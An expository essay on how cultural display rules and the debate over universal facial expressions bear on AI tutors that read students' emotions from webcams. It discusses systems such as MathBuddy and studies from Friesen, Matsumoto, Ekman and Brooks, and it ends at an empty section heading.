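# Cultural differences in facial expressions and gestures, and tutors that misread students' emotions

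## How a tutor reads a student's feelings from a camera

An emotion-recognising tutor is a program that estimates a student's emotional state from signals such as video and adapts its teaching to the estimate. Typically the student works alone at a computer while software checks the webcam image of their face for signs of confusion, boredom or interest. The program then offers encouragement, changes its explanation or moves on to something harder. Good human tutors make these adjustments without much thought, and developers hope to extend the same help to students who have no human tutor. But people grow up with different habits of showing emotion, and developers train the software on a limited set of faces and a limited set of people's opinions about those faces.

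In an invented case, Ayu, who is fifteen, is working through a probability problem with such a tutor and no longer follows it. She learned early that pupils should not let a teacher see them struggle, so she smiles at the screen and types "ok". The software labels the smile as happiness, and the program treats happiness as a good sign and gives her a harder question. No component failed. Ayu did smile, and most observers would have called the smile happy, but she was confused, and the software had no access to what she felt.

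### From the image to the label

A program first finds the face in the video frame, crops it, straightens it and evens out the lighting. Developers then take one of two main approaches.

One method is to measure the student's facial movements as action units, the numbered elementary movements in the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Unit 4 lowers the brow, unit 7 tightens the eyelids and unit 12 pulls the corners of the mouth into a smile. The units describe muscle movements without identifying what the person feels.

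*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to pass such measurements to a tutor built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The software estimates the strength of eight action units in a short video, keeps the highest value for each and converts it into words using fixed thresholds. A value of 1.5 for unit 4 becomes "slightly knits eyebrows", and a value of 3.0 for unit 12 becomes "strongly smiles". The software puts the phrase before the tutor's instructions, and the language model writes a reply. Five human raters compared these replies with those of a tutor that had only the text. On responsiveness to the student's expression, their average preference for the face-aware tutor ranged from 0.17 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.51 with Claude Opus 4.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. However, GPT-5.1 played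 the student and picked its expressions from clips of people imitating set faces. The raters could therefore judge whether a reply suited an expression, but the study could not test whether the tutor understood a real student's feelings or helped anyone learn.

Developers using the other method skip the action units and train a neural network on a large collection of face pictures, each labeled with the emotion a human annotator chose for it. The network learns its own features, which are patterns of shape and shading that go with each label, and then assigns a probability to every emotion on its list. This is the usual form of facial expression recognition. A network that scores 80% when tested on such pictures has matched the annotators' labels 80% of the time. The score doesn't measure how often the annotators were right about the people in the pictures.

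### MathBuddy, from webcam to reply

*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics tutor in which the student chats with a language model and can leave the webcam on. The tutor estimates the student's emotion separately from the typed message and from the face.

The team trained a small language model to detect boredom, engagement or neutrality in text, and its best version reached 62% accuracy. MathBuddy reads faces with face-api.js, a free software library that runs in the web browser and sorts faces into happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted and neutral. If it finds no face, the result is neutral.

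A student's expression can change between messages, so the program has to choose one. It divides the interval into stretches of unchanged expression and scores each stretch as *d* × 2^(−*a*/120), where *d* is its length in seconds and *a* is the number of seconds since it ended. A twelve-second frown that ended two minutes ago scores 6 and an eight-second smile that just ended scores 8, so the program chooses the smile.

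MathBuddy then reduces both estimates to positive, neutral or negative. Engagement and happiness count as positive, while boredom, anger, disgust, fear and sadness count as negative. Surprise counts as neutral because it can be positive or negative and the program has no context to tell which. When the estimates from the text and the face disagree, MathBuddy uses the non-neutral one, or the more confident one if neither is neutral.

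The result enters the language model's instructions as a single word. The instructions tell the model to act as an experienced maths teacher who guides the student with questions, and to motivate the student if the emotion is negative or challenge the student if it is positive. Kar and colleagues' description of the design has the tutor motivate neutral students, but their introduction and the instructions they print have it challenge them. This inconsistency doesn't affect Ayu. Her "ok" would probably be classified as neutral and her smile as happy, so the merged word would be "Positive" and the tutor would challenge her.

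Kar and colleagues tested several tutoring models on 327 written conversations, detecting emotion from the text alone, without a camera. A scoring model compared each reply with a reference reply. In the headline result, LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, beat the reference 59% of the time without the emotion feature and 82% with it. Under a longer set of teaching instructions, it won 46% of the time with or without the feature, so the gain depended heavily on the prompt. In a further test on a smaller model, adding the emotion word alone lowered the win rate from 28% to 21%, while adding the word with advice on what to do about it raised the rate to 37%.

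The user study did use the camera. Thirty people aged 15 to 55, most of them members of the Austrian university where the team works, each solved one problem with the emotion feature on and one with it off. They rated the tutor somewhat higher with the feature on, and their positive expressions lasted slightly longer (1.14 seconds versus 0.93). Their test scores can't show whether the feature helped them learn more, because they took the knowledge test only before the first session and after the second.

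Afterwards the participants reviewed their own conversations and corrected the emotion labels. This is the only part of the evaluation that bears on what students felt. The system's labels matched theirs 60% of the time. It detected 98% of the moments they called negative, but they agreed with only 57% of its negative labels, and it recognised only 15% of their neutral moments. Kar and colleagues attribute these errors to the rule that lets any hint of emotion override neutrality. The camera also contributed heavily. The text model never detected boredom, its only negative state, so the negative labels must have come from the face. The 60% figure may overstate the system's accuracy, because participants were editing labels they could already see.

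### Confusion is not on the usual list

Most emotion software works with six "basic" emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Godwin-Jones (2026), in *Profiling learners’ affective engagement*, traces this list to research from the 1970s which held that all humans share a recognisable expression for each of the six. The states that matter most in study are confusion, boredom, frustration, interest and engagement, which researchers group as learning-related states. A six-emotion classifier cannot detect any of them. MathBuddy's printed instructions list confusion among the negative emotions, but neither of its detectors can output it.

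The tutor therefore has to assign a confused face to another category. In *ConfusionBench*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the most reliable facial sign of confusion in earlier research is a lowered brow with tightened eyelids (units 4 and 7). A lowered brow is also part of the standard description of an angry face, so the tutor may classify a student who is only thinking hard as angry, and therefore as negative and in need of motivation. Even the tutor that Feng and colleagues built, which uses no emotion labels, measures unit 4 but not unit 7.

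Visible signs of confusion may also last only a second or two, so Dong and colleagues cut student videos into two-second clips and had two experts judge which ones showed confusion. They tested two general-purpose models that accept video, without training them for the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview classified 80% of 450 clips correctly, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, classified 69% correctly. On ten five-minute recordings, Gemini marked 201 episodes of confusion, while the reference annotation had 101. A tutor that stepped in at each episode Gemini marked would interrupt about twice as often as it should.

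These scores measure agreement with experts about visible signs. The researchers did not ask the students what they felt. When the researchers chose clips for the experts, they usually treated a smile as evidence against confusion, which is sensible for students who don't smile when confused. A clip of Ayu would probably never have reached the experts, so a model that called her confused could not have gotten credit for it.

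Engagement raises a different problem, because people disagree about what the word covers. In this field it means how involved a student is in the task, as judged by observers, by the student or from behaviour. Khan, Abedi and Colella (2022), in *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement*, divide it into behaviour (such as staying on task), feeling (such as excitement) and thinking (such as willingness to take on something hard). A camera can capture behaviour fairly well, feeling only partly and thinking very little. In the thirty student datasets that Khan and colleagues reviewed, definitions varied widely, and very few datasets used a scale that psychologists had validated.

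### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Some companies already say their tutors can read students' feelings from a camera. EverTutor Live, from SigIQ.ai, teaches English and mathematics for the American graduate entrance exam through spoken conversation. Its maker, Karttikeya Mangalam, wrote at its launch that the tutor uses the live camera feed to gauge a student's engagement and changes its instruction when the student seems confused. When a commenter joked that it would catch the "fake nod" of someone who has understood nothing and wants to move on, Mangalam conceded that the recognition was "not perfect yet" and that the company still had to work on cues such as fake nods.

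Other systems rely on the voice. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) from that July's artificial intelligence conference, describes a reporter's trial of a learning agent that follows the learner's state from the sound and content of speech. The agent adjusts its wording and pace partly in response to changes in the learner's emotions. The reporter also observed that emotion recognition at the conference was generally less stable when there was background noise, and that it was affected by the way a person happened to be speaking.

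Research prototypes have more specialised uses. *An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback* (2026) describes a tutor for people practising presentations. NTU Singapore announced EmoSense in June in *Local AI Technology Makes Student Emotions Visible, Helping Teachers Refine Teaching Strategies* (2026). EmoSense combines facial analysis with students' self-reports and passes the result to a teacher.

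### Where culture can enter

Culture can affect this chain at four points. The first is what students show, before the software is involved. Ayu's smile followed a display rule, a learned social rule about when, to whom and how strongly a person may show an emotion, so measuring her mouth more accurately would not have helped. The same problem arises with voices. Godwin-Jones cites work by Dorn and colleagues in which emotion software misjudged the tone and intent of speakers of African American Vernacular English.

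Annotators' own habits influence the labels they give. In the MathBuddy project, four people with academic backgrounds, aged 27 to 38, labelled the students' written messages. Although the group was small and fairly similar, their agreement in the first round, corrected for chance, was only 40%. Khan and colleagues found that many engagement datasets relied on untrained students or freelancers, in at least one case with no guidance on what "engagement" meant. Such annotators fall back on their own idea of an attentive student, which they formed in particular classrooms. Feng and colleagues used no emotion labels, but they still had to decide how much brow movement counts as "slightly". They set those thresholds through internal discussion and by trying the software on members of their team.

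A network learns the link between face and label from the people in its training pictures, and it may link them less well for people who hold or move their faces differently. Kar and colleagues tested their face detector on 189 pictures, which they combined to cover different ages and include neurodivergent people, and report 76% accuracy for the whole set. That overall figure doesn't show whether, or how much, accuracy varied between cultural groups.

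The last step is how the student takes the tutor's response. Encouragement after a mistake may strike one student as kind and another as a public remark on her failure. Direct evidence on cultural differences in these reactions is thin, but two studies suggest that developers should not assume students will respond well. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students had one session with what they believed was a human tutor and one with what they believed was an AI, though the same human wrote the feedback in both. Some students said they had spoken more casually to the "human" and more curtly to the "AI", so a student's belief about the tutor can change the signals that the software measures. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) followed students who had just shown confusion and found no detectable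 link between a tutor's encouraging language and their understanding in the next turn. Encouragement may still have a slower effect on persistence or on trust in the tutor. The result is nonetheless awkward for a system like MathBuddy, because encouragement is a large part of its response to a "Negative" label.

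## How rules about showing emotion differ between cultures

People grow up with different norms about which feelings to show and in front of whom. Psychologists disagree about whether a face reveals emotion in a way that people everywhere would recognise, but researchers on both sides accept this. A tutor that uses a camera to read students' emotions therefore has to account for these norms whichever side is right.

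These norms are the display rules that shaped Ayu's smile, and Ekman (1993) calls them "culture-specific prescriptions". Children learn them early and soon follow them with little thought. Matsumoto, in *Culture and Emotional Expression*, lists what people can do with a feeling besides showing it. A boy upset by a bad mark, for example, can dampen his expression by frowning less than he feels like frowning, neutralise it by showing nothing, or mask it with a different expression, such as a smile. He can also qualify it by letting the upset show and adding a rueful smile as a comment on it, or exaggerate it by looking more upset than he is, perhaps so that the teacher will go easy on him.

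These choices would mislead a tutor in different ways. Dampening may make the boy's brow movement too small for the software to detect. If he neutralises, the software will label his face neutral, which is correct as a description of the face. Masking is worse, because the label then names an emotion he doesn't feel, as it did for Ayu.

Matsumoto adds that culture also affects which events cause emotion in the first place. If two pupils get the same mark and only one looks disappointed, the other may be hiding her disappointment, or she may feel none because marks matter less in her family. A camera can't distinguish these cases, and neither could the best-known experiment on display rules.

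### Friesen's film experiment

For his 1972 doctoral dissertation, supervised by Ekman, Wallace Friesen secretly filmed fifty American and Japanese students while they watched neutral films and then stressful ones. When the students were alone, the two groups' faces were much alike. Ekman counted how often each emotional expression appeared during the last three minutes of the neutral film and the three minutes of the final stressful clip, and the American and Japanese frequencies correlated at 0.88. Expressions that were common in one group were therefore common in the other, but a correlation can't show that both groups made them equally often or equally strongly.

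In the famous version, the students then watched again with an experimenter in the room. The Americans kept grimacing, while the Japanese covered their disgust with smiles. Matsumoto (1993) describes the Japanese as "invariably smiling", but in his later chapter he writes only that they "tended to smile more" than the Americans.

Alan Fridlund, a psychologist who had worked within Ekman's theory before breaking with it, pointed out in the early 1990s that the usual account of the dissertation leaves out a condition. According to *Inside-Out*, his 2019 paper with Crivelli, the students first watched the film alone, then watched with an experimenter present, and finally answered an interviewer's questions while the film played again. The two groups' faces were still similar when the experimenter was merely present, and differed only during the interview.

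Ekman replied in 2017. He acknowledged the extra condition but put the events in another order: the interview came first, without a difference, and the difference appeared when the students then watched with the authority figure in the room. He took the similarity during the interview as further evidence that expressions are universal. Crivelli and Fridlund answer that this gets the logic backwards. The prediction was that company would bring out the cultural difference, and in one of the two social conditions it did not, so the prediction partly failed. I

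n either telling, though, the groups differed in only one of the two social settings, so having someone else in the room was not enough to produce the smiles.

A tutoring program asks questions and waits for answers, which makes it more like Friesen's interviewer than like a silent companion. But the experiment can't show whether students would see software as an authority and smile at it for that reason.

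*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, still gives the short version of Friesen's result, describing it as a contrast between students alone and students with a high-status experimenter.

Fridlund's other objection goes deeper. For a display rule to explain the difference, both groups must have felt the same thing and shown it differently. Friesen never asked the students what they felt. Perhaps the Japanese students were as disgusted as the Americans and hid it, or perhaps an interview with a researcher changed their mood. Crivelli and Fridlund doubt that anyone could ever establish that two cultural groups had identical feelings. That standard seems too strict to me as a general rule for psychology, since

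 it would rule out most comparisons between any two people, but Friesen's study doesn't meet even a modest version of it.

Ekman later weakened the contrast between private and public expressions, writing in 1997 that some people may follow display rules even when alone, or may imagine an audience and behave as if it were there. By then, experiments had shown that people's expressions change depending on who they believe is nearby. Crivelli and Fridlund conclude that researchers can no longer treat the expressions people make when alone as free of culture. A student at home with the webcam on is in an even less private setting than Friesen's students, who didn't know about the camera.

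### Forty similar women

Matsumoto and Kupperbusch (2001), in *Idiocentric and allocentric differences in emotional expression*, fixed several of these problems. They asked participants what they felt and added a control group that watched the films alone both times. They also studied forty European American women rather than comparing countries. They used a questionnaire to measure how much each woman put the needs of family, friends and neighbours before her own, then split the group at the median score into a more individualistic half and a more collectivistic half.

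The women watched pleasant clips, such as a puppy playing with a flower, and unpleasant ones, such as an amputation. Half of them watched the second time with the "professor in charge of the research" sitting beside the television, facing them. Afterwards, 183 students rated fifteen-second clips of the women's faces for seven emotions, on scales from 1 to 9.

During the amputation film, the collectivistic women looked happier with the professor there than they had alone (their average rating rose from 2.11 to 3.66) and much less sad (4.42 to 2.67). The individualistic women barely changed. Collectivistic women who watched the second time alone looked less happy than before, so repetition can't explain the increase. Yet the two groups reported the same feelings, and the professor's presence made no detectable difference to those reports. Among the ten collectivistic women who had company,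 those who felt least happy during the unpleasant films tended to look happiest (a correlation of −0.81), so a tutor that took happy faces as a sign of happiness would have judged these women's feelings less accurately than one that ignored their faces.

The study had only ten women, and its main significance tests treat the 183 raters as the sample. The tests show that other raters would probably see the same smiles on these women, but not that other women would smile. The results for the pleasant films were also less clear-cut than Matsumoto's later summary, in which collectivistic participants masked their positive feelings and individualistic ones did not. With the professor present, the individualistic women's apparent happiness fell from 3.84 to 2.74, a larger drop than the collectivistic women's (2.71 to 2.43).

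### The first second and the next few

Matsumoto and a colleague photographed 84 judo competitors from 35 countries at the 2004 Olympics. Most winners smiled at the end of their matches and most losers did not, with no significant difference between cultural groups. None of the silver medallists smiled when they lost the final. At the medal ceremony, about half an hour after the day's last match, 54 of 56 athletes smiled. Matsumoto interprets this as a display rule, shared by every group, that people should be good losers.

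A later analysis of the same athletes followed their faces over the next few seconds. According to Gallant and colleagues, the athletes' first reactions were alike, but those from individualistic countries then kept expressing their emotions, while those from collectivistic countries masked them more.

If students' faces behave this way in classrooms, which is uncertain, the emotion a tutor detects depends on timing. MathBuddy, for example, would choose an eight-second smile over the one-second frown before it.

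### What people in 32 countries think they should show

Filming faces is slow, so researchers have relied heavily on questionnaires. In *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge*, Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2005) built one that offers five ways of handling an emotion: show it as it is, dampen it, exaggerate it, qualify it or mask it. In *Mapping expressive differences around the world*, Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues then gave the questionnaire to more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. It covered anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and distinguished between an in-group of family and friends and an out-group of less familiar people, such as colleagues.

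Across countries, people generally thought it right to show more emotion to the in-group than to the out-group, and to hold back to some degree. On average, people in collectivistic countries endorsed less expression than people in individualistic ones. The gap looks modest on the chart in Matsumoto's chapter, where country averages run from roughly 0.39 to 0.51. Hong Kong is at the low end, Canada and Zimbabwe are at the high end, and Germany is close to Japan and South Korea. The chart shows only averages, not how widely people within each country differ.

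*Emotion displays in media* (Vander Wege, Sánchez González and colleagues, 2014) summarises the survey as finding that people in individualistic countries approved of showing more negative emotion to the in-group than to the out-group. People in more collectivistic countries thought it more appropriate to show negative emotions, above all anger, contempt and disgust, to outsiders, because anger threatens the group they depend on. It is hard to say whether a student would see a teacher as in-group or out-group, and harder still to say this of a computer program.

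These differences also depend on the emotion. Safdar and colleagues compared Japanese, Canadian and American respondents and found that the Japanese favoured showing emotions such as anger less than the others did, but that the groups did not differ on sadness or fear (described in Paoli, Giubilei and De Gregorio, 2022, *Tears of Joy as an Emotional Expression of the Meaning of Life*). A general rule that Japanese students hide their feelings would therefore be wrong even as a summary of what Japanese respondents say.

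The questionnaire records only what people think they should do, and a larger sample would not fix that. Crivelli and Fridlund object that the term "display rule" has quietly changed its meaning, from a process that alters an expression before it reaches the face to an opinion about good behaviour. The criticism is fair, but such opinions are still worth knowing when a pupil is deciding what to let a teacher see.

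### Migration and expressive faces

Besides individualism, migration history may help explain these differences. Rychlowska and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a country's expressiveness depends partly on how many different peoples settled there over the past five hundred years. *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion*, a 2018 study, contrasts Argentina and New Zealand, whose settlers came from many places, with Finland and South Korea, whose settlers came from far fewer. Its reasoning is that settlers without a common language or norms had to rely more on faces and gestures to get along, and that the habit may have continued after it was no longer needed.

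The idea does not follow the usual division between East and West, since it groups Finland with South Korea. Wood and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments and found support for a link between a mixed settlement history and expressions that other people recognise more easily. These findings are correlations between countries, which differ in many other ways, and a country's settlement history is only very indirect evidence about one pupil's expressions.

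### What children learn to hide

Children learn display rules largely at home. *Children's Self-Regulation in Cultural Contexts* (Jaramillo, Rendón and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of mothers in Germany, India, Nepal, South Korea and the United States. German and European American mothers encouraged their children to express negative emotions. Indian and Nepalese mothers found such outbursts distressing and tried to step in before the child became upset.

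Vander Wege and colleagues report that school-aged children in Nepal, India, Iran, Morocco, China and South Korea are more likely to hide their emotions, especially anger, than children in the United States or Western Europe. Indian, Korean and Iranian children conceal anger more from their parents than from their peers, while American and Dutch children do the reverse. So an Iranian girl who is fed up with a tutoring program might show it in class among friends but hide it at home beside her father, and the program would then read her differently in each place.

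Dzokoto, Osei-Tutu and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana*, searched a collection of Akan proverbs for advice about emotion and found some that restrict showing pride. They studied proverbs because people in Ghana often communicate indirectly, so asking them directly about their rules, including by questionnaire, may not work well. Proverbs record what elders recommend, and the researchers did not observe any children. Still, Ghanaian teachers use these proverbs in their lessons, so a pupil who solves a hard problem there may have heard that she shouldn't look too pleased about it.

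The studies closest to schoolwork in this research used children's games. Gallant and colleagues describe a study of 149 children under four who matched coloured stickers to animal pictures and either succeeded or failed. Japanese children showed less pride, shame and sadness than European American and African American children. In another study, 81 eight-year-old boys played a computer game. Chinese boys smiled more intensely when they played in a team than when they played alone, but Dutch boys did not show this difference. A tutor that takes smiles as a sign of interest could therefore underrate a Chinese boy's interest simply because he is working alone.

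None of these studies filmed pupils who were confused during a lesson. Confusion and boredom are not among the survey's seven emotions either, and it isn't obvious which of the seven they resemble. Vander Wege and colleagues distinguish powerful negative emotions such as anger, which threaten other people, from powerless ones such as sadness, which call for their support. Collectivistic cultures tend to restrain powerful emotions and accept powerless ones. If confusion is a request for help, the norms that restrain anger might not apply to it. But a confused look can also suggest that the teacher explained badly, or embarrass the pupil in front of the class, and then the pupil has good reason to hide it. Ayu's smile is plausible in that case, but the research on anger can't establish how common such smiles are.

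Display rules also affect the people who read faces, including those who label pictures for software. *Emotion perception across cultures* (Engelmann and Pogosyan, 2013) describes an experiment in which observers rated both how strong an expression looked and how strongly the person felt. For weak expressions, Japanese observers rated the feeling as stronger than the display, as if allowing for restraint. Americans did not, and for strong expressions they rated the display as stronger than the feeling. Such habits may contribute to the in-group advantage, people's tendency to read their own group's faces more accurately.

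### From a country to one student

Software that adjusts to a student's country could still misjudge many individual students. Suppose average expressiveness in two countries differs by half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium-sized gap. If expressiveness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both countries, and one student is picked at random from each, the student from the more expressive country will be the more expressive of the two about 64% of the time. Guessing by country is therefore better than chance, but wrong for more than a third of pairs.

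Differences within a country can make generalizing as difficult as differences between countries. Matsumoto and Kupperbusch found their contrast among women who shared a nationality, an ethnic group and a university. In a study that Gallant and colleagues reviewed, children from the French Riviera were better than children from Paris at producing expressions on request. Ancestry is no more reliable a guide than nationality to how people show emotion. Another study in the review, of 163 three-year-old girls, found that those adopted from China by American families made more expressions of disgust than those growing up in China.

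Gallant and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat nationality as culture, or who group very different populations under labels such as "East Asian". These labels fit students who have moved between countries poorly, and those students' habits may change further after the move. Even an accurate average may not describe an individual. Matsumoto, who has done more than most to collect these averages, ends his chapter with a list of basic questions that research had yet to address, including how closely a culture's display rules match how its individual members behave.

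## The case that facial expressions are largely shared

The idea of display rules depends on people having expressions to hide. In the usual account of Friesen's experiment, the Japanese students would have looked disgusted if they hadn't smiled, and an American would have recognised the look. Many psychologists think people everywhere link many facial movements with similar meanings, while culture affects how strongly people make the movements, when they hold them back, and some details of their form. People can hold this view without claiming that a face proves what someone feels, and some of its most recent supporters deny that claim.

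### The Fore of Papua New Guinea

In the late 1960s Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, separately showed photographs of faces to people in several countries and found that most chose the same emotion words. But all these people had access to films and magazines, and could have learned from them what an angry face looks like. Ekman therefore studied the Fore of New Guinea, who had seen little or no such media.

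The first results, from 1969, were mixed. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces them. Among the Fore, 99% of those who answered in Pidgin and 82% of those who answered in Fore called the smiling face happy. For the other faces, the expected word never got more than 56%, and most of those answering in Fore called the sad face angry. The Fore mostly did better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six words, but Americans scored between 69% and 97%.

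Ekman and Friesen (1971), in *Constants across cultures in the face and emotion*, changed the task by telling each person a short story and asking which photograph matched it. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two. In the happiness story, friends have come to visit. In the fear story, someone sits alone in a house without a knife, an axe or a bow, and a wild pig stands in the doorway and won't leave.

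This time the adults did much better. Depending on which other faces were on offer, they picked the expected one 86% to 100% of the time for happiness, 82% to 87% for anger, 69% to 87% for sadness, 77% to 89% for disgust and 65% to 71% for surprise, where guessing would give 33%. Children scored between 76% and 100%. The Penn State chapter remarks that the children seemed to do better than the adults, but they had only two photographs to choose from, so guessing alone would have got them to 50%. They also never had to tell a frightened face from a surprised one in the fear story, which is where the adults had trouble:

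| Other two faces on offer in the fear story | Number of adults | Chose the fearful face |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness, disgust | 31 | 87% |
| Anger, happiness | 35 | 86% |
| Disgust, happiness | 26 | 85% |
| Anger, disgust | 92 | 64% |
| Surprise, disgust | 31 | 52% |
| Surprise, happiness | 65 | 48% |
| Surprise, sadness | 57 | 28% |

When Fore adults heard the pig story and chose among happy, surprised and fearful faces, 48% picked the fearful one. Someone who could rule out the happy face but couldn't tell fear from surprise would pick the fearful face half the time. When the alternatives were surprise and sadness, adults did slightly worse than guessing. The Fore studies are therefore good evidence of shared meaning for happiness, anger, sadness and probably disgust, but poor evidence that the Fore distinguished fear from surprise.

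### Choosing from a list

The oldest objection to this research rests on the same arithmetic. If researchers supply the answers, people can reach the right one by elimination, and agreement looks higher than it is. Gendron (2014) adds that among the studies of isolated societies, only those that supplied an emotion word or a story produced robust evidence of universality. From a story about a man whose child has died, the listener knows which concept to look for, and finding the best match is easier than looking at a face and saying what it means. When researchers showed single photographs to the Bahinemo, another New Guinea group, the Bahinemo called every face angry.

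Ekman replies that Izard also let people describe the faces in their own words, and agreement across cultures held for most emotions. That answers the worry that people chose faces by elimination for literate countries, but not for the Fore. Two of the Fore stories, as Penn State reproduces them, contain no emotion word, which helps a little. The surprise story is about a person looking at something "new and unexpected", and one disgust story is about a bad smell. Adults still chose the expected face at least about two-thirds of the time.

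In 1987, Ekman and colleagues tried another format, which let participants report a blend of emotions. People from ten cultures chose one label for each photograph, then saw each photograph again and rated how strongly it showed each of seven emotions. In every culture, the expected emotion got the highest rating. In the single-label round, the lowest score for any emotion in any country was 60%, for disgust in Japan. The researchers still supplied the words, and all the faces were white.

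Sneddon, McKeown and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Dynamic Ratings of Positive and Negative Natural Emotional Behaviour*, used almost no emotion words. They showed 228 people in Northern Ireland, Serbia, Guatemala and Peru twelve clips of people in the United Kingdom having emotional conversations, with the sound filtered to make the speech unintelligible. As each clip played, viewers moved a dot along a line between "very strongly negative" and "very strongly positive". Overall, viewers in the four countries agreed on whether each clip was positive or negative. In one clip, the countries' average ratings rose and fell almost together (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between any two countries), but in another the Peruvian ratings drifted slightly against the others. Viewers in Northern Ireland usually gave the most extreme ratings.

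I think this is better evidence than the photographs, because nobody posed for the researchers or chose from a list, but it is also coarser. Agreement on positive and negative would be enough for MathBuddy, which reduces every emotion to positive, negative or neutral, but not for a tutor that has to tell a bored student from a confused one.

### The in-group advantage

Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled studies of emotion recognition across cultures in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). People recognised emotions in other cultures at better than chance levels, but did better with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a set of notes to a book by Lisa Feldman Barrett, a prominent critic of the universal view, reports that average agreement in these studies was just under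 80% for faces from the viewer's own culture and 68% for faces from other cultures, across 87 articles and more than 22,000 people.

Supporters of the shared view stress the 68%, which is far above guessing. The gap of about twelve points also matters, because a reader who is right 68% of the time makes 32 mistakes in a hundred, compared with 20 for one who is right 80% of the time.

The in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more exposure to each other, which Elfenbein and Ambady measured by whether the groups lived in the same nation, how near they were and how much they telephoned each other. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities' expressions than minorities were at judging theirs. If that holds for the people who label training pictures, a workforce drawn mostly from the majority will make more mistakes on minority faces than a mostly minority workforce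 would make on majority faces.

Barrett's notes attribute the advantage to practice, because people see more faces from their own culture and get better at reading their structure. Elfenbein's explanation is that expressions have dialects. *Toward a Dialect Theory*, a 2007 paper by Elfenbein, Beaupré and colleagues, proposes that cultures express the same emotions with slightly different facial movements, as regions pronounce the same language differently, and that these differences can make faces harder to read across cultures. Small differences cause confusion only when two expressions are already similar. The paper gives the example of a French speaker who told people she had knitted her sweater on the "sheep", meaning the ship. Fear and surprise are easy to confuse in the same way, while hardly anyone mistakes a happy face for something else.

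A dialect, unlike a display rule, doesn't involve suppressing an expression. Two people who both show shame freely but use somewhat different muscles to do it have different dialects.

To test the theory, Elfenbein and colleagues photographed 60 people from Quebec and Gabon posing expressions. Both groups were educated in French, so the emotion words did not need translating, which is a common source of error. Muscle use differed most clearly for contempt, shame and serenity. It also differed for happiness, anger, sadness and surprise, but the researchers detected no difference for embarrassment, fear or disgust. They had expected the most variation in emotions that people direct at one another and the least in those close to reflexes. The results for contempt and disgust fit this prediction, but those for embarrassment and surprise contradicted it.

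In a second study, students from both places judged these photographs and a set that the researchers had standardised so that every poser made the same facial movements. The in-group advantage appeared only for the unstandardised photographs, and was strongest for the expressions with the clearest dialects. If viewers had tried less hard with foreign faces, or relied on stereotypes, they should have judged those faces less accurately in both sets.

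Standardising muscle movements may not remove all cultural differences, though. In *Nonverbal “Accents”*, viewers could tell Japanese nationals from Japanese Americans at better than chance even when expressions were standardised, and they were more accurate when the faces showed emotion than when they were neutral.

A more serious doubt is whether the in-group advantage extends beyond posed faces. Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) registered their plan in advance and had 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese people judge moving faces from both countries, some posed and some spontaneous. In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, they conclude that their results challenge the robustness of the advantage. Whose face it was mattered to both Dutch and Chinese viewers, but that doesn't mean each group read its own faces best. Spontaneous expressions are more relevant to a tutor, since a student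 working alone isn't posing for anyone. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2021) pooled studies of speech and found an in-group advantage there too, which was larger when the two cultures were further apart.

### Copying 4,659 faces in six countries

All these studies start from a short list of emotions. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, started instead from 4,659 varied pictures, most of them found online or taken from films of people reacting to videos. They asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to copy the expressions in front of a webcam, which produced 423,193 photographs. Each person then chose what the expression meant from 48 emotions and mental states, listed in Amharic, Chinese, English or Spanish,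 and rated each choice from 0 to 100. Another 7,957 people rated photographs taken in their own country.

In most face research, viewers in one country who think a picture shows anger may be reacting to the person's age, sex, skin colour or surroundings. Here random people copied each picture, so these features varied while the expression stayed roughly the same. Brooks and colleagues trained a neural network on the copies to predict the original picture's average ratings in each of the six countries. An Ethiopian's copy had the same target ratings as a Venezuelan's, so recognising where a face came from couldn't improve the network's predictions. The network was also given no translations. Each country's 48 words were separate outputs, 288 in all, so it could have learned that the expression Americans call joy is the one Venezuelans call sadness.

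The researchers extracted 28 dimensions, or patterns of facial movement that reliably carried a distinct meaning in at least one country, and judged 21 of them to be widely shared. Twelve had matching translations in all six countries, including boredom, concentration, anger and joy. Four more had near matches, such as contemplation in some countries and doubt in others. The last five, including confusion and interest, had effects in the same direction everywhere but were not statistically significant in Ethiopia, which had by far the smallest sample (149 people copying and 78 rating). Among the other seven, the look that three countries linked with awkwardness meant determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela.

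Across the six countries, 63% of the variation in meaning was shared. Brooks and colleagues attribute the other 37% to a mix of real cultural difference, imperfect translation and sampling error, which they can't separate. The shared portion could therefore be higher than 63%. It could also be lower for the world as a whole, since everyone in the study had a webcam and many came through online job platforms. Gendron (2018) argues that small-scale societies show much more diversity.

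The researchers stress that the ratings record what a face conveys to other people. Participants could make a bored face without being bored, so a tutor can learn from the ratings only how observers would read a student.

### Faces and reported feelings

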